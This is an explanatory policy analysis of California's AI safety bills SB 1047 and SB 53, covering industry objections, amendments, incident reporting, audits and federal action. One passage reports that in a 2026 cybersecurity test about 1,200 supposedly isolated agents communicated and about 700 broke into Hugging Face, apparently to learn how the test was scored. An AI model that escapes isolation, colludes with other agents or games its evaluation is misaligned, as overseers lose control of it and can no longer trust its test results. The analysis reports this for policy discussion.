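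The number of open releases SB 1047 would have stopped depended partly on training costs. Understanding AI pointed out that if developers learned to build leading models for less than $100 million, the bill would not apply to them, and that if costs rose high enough, nobody could afford to give models away. Between those extremes, it expected weaker open models to coexist with stronger closed ones. This prediction is more plausible than an end to open release, but it was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

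### Does SB 53 discourage open release?

SB 53 has none of the three rules that caused most of this dispute: a required shutdown capability, a ban on unreasonably risky releases and a duty of reasonable care to prevent misuse. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so the law's disclosure duties apply. A large frontier developer's safety framework has to cover the security of model weights, but only "unreleased" ones.

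The coalition's remaining objection in July 2025 was that developers cannot report incidents in models that other people control. The bill's July text gave this objection some basis. It required a developer to plan for monitoring incidents only "to the extent" that it controlled the model, but the separate duty to report incidents had no such limit. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification of them, counted as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

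Wiener narrowed the definitions on 5 September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September hearing, unauthorised access or modification now counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The same applies to loss of control, for which property damage had previously been enough. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A stranger who fine-tunes an openly licensed model usually has permission to do so, and modifying it would not by itself cause a reportable incident.

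The final law still does not exempt models that others control. If someone used a modified copy to cause a catastrophe, the original developer might have to report it. But the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer does not have to monitor every computer that holds a copy. The coalition's practical objection is therefore weak against the final law, although the coalition did not get the explicit cut-off it wanted for modified models.

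No American developer appears to have publicly cited SB 53 as a reason for withholding weights since the law took effect in January 2026. Companies don't always explain such decisions, and they have other reasons to keep weights private, such as selling access to the model. A drop in American open releases would therefore not by itself show that the law was responsible.

China's lead in open models doesn't show that SB 1047 would have ended the open release of large models. In 2024 Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese anyway. The Markup reported that three of the top six open models already came from China in August 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law,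 according to a ranking method Stoica had helped devise.

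## How were Boykin's objections to SB 53 and the call for federal rules answered?

Wiener gave Boykin little direct reply at the July 2025 hearing. He said some of the opposition's points were open to discussion and named audits as the main disagreement. He answered more fully through the amendments of 5 September, addressing much of what Boykin had raised but rejecting his main proposal, which was to regulate models according to their risk.

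### Which models did the bill cover?

Boykin had a point about smaller models, because the July text required a large developer's safety protocol to cover them too, unless the company justified leaving them out.

Boykin had asked about small models made by large companies, but the sponsors' reply was about small companies. In a letter of 7 August, Encode (2025) and its co-sponsors wrote that the bill would "impose no burden on smaller companies".

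The September amendments resolved this objection by limiting the safety framework and transparency report requirements to frontier models, so they no longer cover a large developer's minor tools. But Wiener relied more heavily on company size, raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, although Boykin had proposed replacing size with a test of risk.

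### Would disclosure help attackers?

In its July letter, excerpted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition compared the required description of cybersecurity practices to a bank publishing its camera locations and guards' routines. The comparison did not account for the bill's redaction clause, which even in the July text let a developer make any redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

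Chamber of Progress objected to that clause because developers also had to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, which might itself reveal sensitive information. But the bill required this description only to the extent that the reason for the redaction allowed, so a company did not have to explain a redaction fully if it could not do so safely.

Wiener still made concessions. The July text required developers to write a protocol "in specific detail" and to include how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, which was one of Boykin's examples. The September text dropped both requirements. It also stopped requiring developers to publish their assessments of risks from models used inside the company. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

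The coalition then objected to the confidential summaries too. It called reporting every three months unnecessary, although the bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule. It also quoted a warning from the governor's working group that specific details of "concrete vulnerabilities" need careful disclosure. That warning is about public disclosure, so it only weakly supports an objection to confidential summaries. The coalition's worry that hackers might steal the summaries from the state is more reasonable, because confidential files can leak.

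*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasts SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act. European developers give their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California requires developers to publish a less detailed version. No attack on an AI company appears to have been publicly traced to a document published under SB 53. This is mildly reassuring, but the law has been in force for less than a year and attackers rarely reveal how they prepared.

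### Should incident reporting be national?

The committee's analysis gave some support to Boykin's suggestion that incident reporting might suit "national coordination". New York's legislature had just passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in SB 53. A developer operating in both states would have to follow two sets of rules for the same incident.

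Wiener answered that there was nothing to coordinate with, telling the committee that Congress was doing "nothing, literally nothing", according to CalMatters' transcript. In its letter of support, Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

The final law accommodates Boykin's point without delaying state reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking SB 53. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the federal government adopting suitable rules and the state choosing to accept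 them. It also applies only to incident reports, so developers must still comply with the rest of SB 53.

### What else did the coalition win?

At the July hearing, Wiener accepted committee amendments that made the bill stricter in some respects. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) singled out a new requirement for outside audits. By September he had dropped the audit requirement, along with several other provisions the coalition disliked. The table compares the bill as amended in July with the text of 5 September, using the two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

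| Subject | After the July hearing | 5 September | Did the coalition get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Yes |
| Highest possible fine | $10 million, for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million | Mostly |
| Harmless, unknowing violations | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | Up to $1 million, depending on severity, with no set time to correct it | No |
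| Changing who counts as a large developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Yes |
| Misleading statements about risk | Prohibited, with no exception for honest mistakes | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable | Mostly |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | More than it asked for |

The coalition had objected to defining contractors as employees, but it suggested protecting both groups under a different term. Wiener instead removed contractors altogether. The committee noted that outside testers and auditors therefore have no protection under the law's whistleblower rules.

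The July version of the bill had separate, much lower limits on fines for minor violations. Wiener replaced these with a single maximum of $1 million, which lowered the maximum fine for the worst violations but raised it a hundredfold for a late document. The coalition's September complaint about large fines for paperwork errors was therefore partly about a side effect of a concession to the industry. A court would still have to set the fine according to the severity of the violation, so the fine for a late document is unlikely to be close to $1 million.

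Audits caused the sharpest disagreement. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told the July hearing that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. She also corrected the claim in the committee's analysis that New York's bill required audits, saying that the version New York had passed did not. The committee left the claim out of its September analysis.

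In September the committee listed TechNet as "oppose unless amended", but warned that some groups "may not have had time to update their positions" after the latest changes. The warning hardly applies to TechNet, which had seen the concessions and still wanted more. Its joint letter with CalChamber and the CCIA specifically discusses the text of 5 September.

### Did the industry contradict itself about small companies?

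In 2024 the coalition warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups, and in 2025 it complained that SB 53 left small developers out. These positions can be reconciled, although together they look opportunistic. The coalition had already called size a poor measure of risk in March 2024, and its later warning about startups concerned their access to open models, not the cost of complying. A group can consistently want a law to cover dangerous models from small companies without making open models scarce.

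Newsom adopted the coalition's argument about model size when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", provided it rested on evidence.

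The working group that Newsom then convened also partly supported each side. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group concluded that computing thresholds, if used at all, work best as an "initial filter" to find developers that deserve a closer look. It still thought computing power might be the most attractive of the measures based on cost. It was more critical of thresholds based on the developer, such as revenue, which it called "generally undesirable". These could miss small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and catch large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

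SB 53 avoids the second problem because revenue matters only once a company has trained a frontier model. It does not fully avoid the first, since a developer with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, and a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not covered. The coalition could fairly cite the report on this point.

Wiener told the July hearing that he used company size because he did not want to "sweep up startups". The July bill acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that the state might then need another law. In a letter to Newsom on 24 September, Encode (2025) and other groups argued that the largest developers "may pose the highest risks", partly because they build their most advanced systems into services that millions of young people use. That is a good reason to regulate large companies, but it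 does little to show that a small company's model could not help someone make a biological weapon.

The coalition's alternative, regulating by risk, would also have been difficult to apply. A company can estimate its computing power and revenue before it starts training a model, but it often can't know what the model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. The coalition itself criticised SB 1047 in 2024 for requiring judgments about a model's dangers before training. In 2025 it suggested using future national or international benchmarks for capabilities, but the excerpts of its letters in the committee's analyses contain no test that the legislature could have adopted that year. Without such a test, regulating by risk would have meant delay or a vaguer law.

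### Did Wiener concede too much?

The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* contains one criticism, which the article partly supports. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step", and Anthropic said it had worked with Wiener on the bill. But KQED also listed TechNet, CalChamber and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents, so the law suited some large developers better than it did their trade associations.

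The committee's July analysis contains a stronger argument against the concessions, although its staff wrote it before Wiener made them. They argued that letting developers assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams, and that the bill could achieve its goals only with outside verification. Two months later, Wiener had given up the audits that the staff had considered essential, and the committee described the bill's enforcement as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

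Wiener had reasons to drop the audit requirement. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener told the July hearing that he needed the administration's support. Developers also still have to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can sue large developers that don't. Without audits, however, the state will depend heavily on employees and the companies themselves to report violations.

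### Was Washington acting?

In September 2024, the coalition told Newsom that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Federal measures did exist then, including President Biden's executive order, and Newsom's veto message also cited federal work on national security risks. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after the veto.

Federal politicians then tried to limit state AI laws before passing a comparable federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Two weeks later, Wiener told the committee that "industry actors" had helped promote the moratorium, but he did not name TechNet. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took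 effect the following month.

The federal government became more active in 2026, but not in the way the coalition had described. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Both interventions are serious, but neither gives the public the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that executives of leading AI companies met Trump at the end of September to endorse an approach favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

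The coalition's claim was therefore accurate at the time, but it was a poor reason to expect lasting federal rules. Wiener's description of Congress has held up better, although the executive branch has acted since then.

### Were the threats remote?

The coalition also claimed in September 2024 that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent", but this began to look doubtful within months. The working group quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It also quoted Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Both companies were assessing their own models and had a commercial interest in appearing careful and advanced, but neither had an obvious reason to invent a danger that could bring more regulation.

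In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. It shows that developers can lose control of their models outside the laboratory, and it came less than two years after the coalition dismissed SB 1047's concerns as remote. But it was far from the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent, so it does not show that a catastrophe was imminent in 2024.

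The incident also shows the drawback of Wiener's decision in September 2025 to narrow the definition of a reportable incident. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI's duty to report the break-in to California would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The earlier definition would have left less room for argument about whether OpenAI had to report it.

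### Have companies complied with SB 53?

Published frameworks are the easiest part of the law to check, but they are weak evidence of its effect. Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that it already published one, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. The main change is that large developers must now keep such documents public and follow them.

There is no official public count of incidents yet. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual summary and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblowers' reports are both due on 1 January 2027. Both will combine and anonymise the information, so they may show how many reports the state received, but not which companies made them or were accused.

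California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns AI safety, but that alone does not make it a test of SB 53. Proving the allegation would not by itself establish a violation of the law, which prescribes no particular safeguards and, as Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed, creates no new liability for harm. To win under SB 53, the state would have to prove something narrower, such as that OpenAI broke its own framework, failed to report an incident or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

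### The audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, a year after Wiener dropped audits from SB 53, Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI. According to CIO Dive's summary, SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Neither law restores the audits that the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required of large developers. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". But the two laws may weaken one objection to compulsory audits. The committee had delayed the audits until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and the new laws are meant to help supply both.

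Senator Jerry McNerney said in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The release calls the framework the first in the nation, but WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a law, alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

TechNet's position on either bill is unclear. The Business Software Alliance opposed AB 1405 in August 2025, but it is a separate association, so its view cannot be attributed to TechNet. Daylami's criticism of compulsory audits cannot be attributed to TechNet either, since Boykin did not mention audits in his own testimony and the 2026 laws are voluntary. Someone other than Boykin may also have presented any position TechNet took in 2026. According to CalMatters' transcript, Dylan Hoffman, who had signed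 the coalition's first letter on SB 1047, spoke for TechNet again that June when the Assembly privacy committee considered two data privacy bills.
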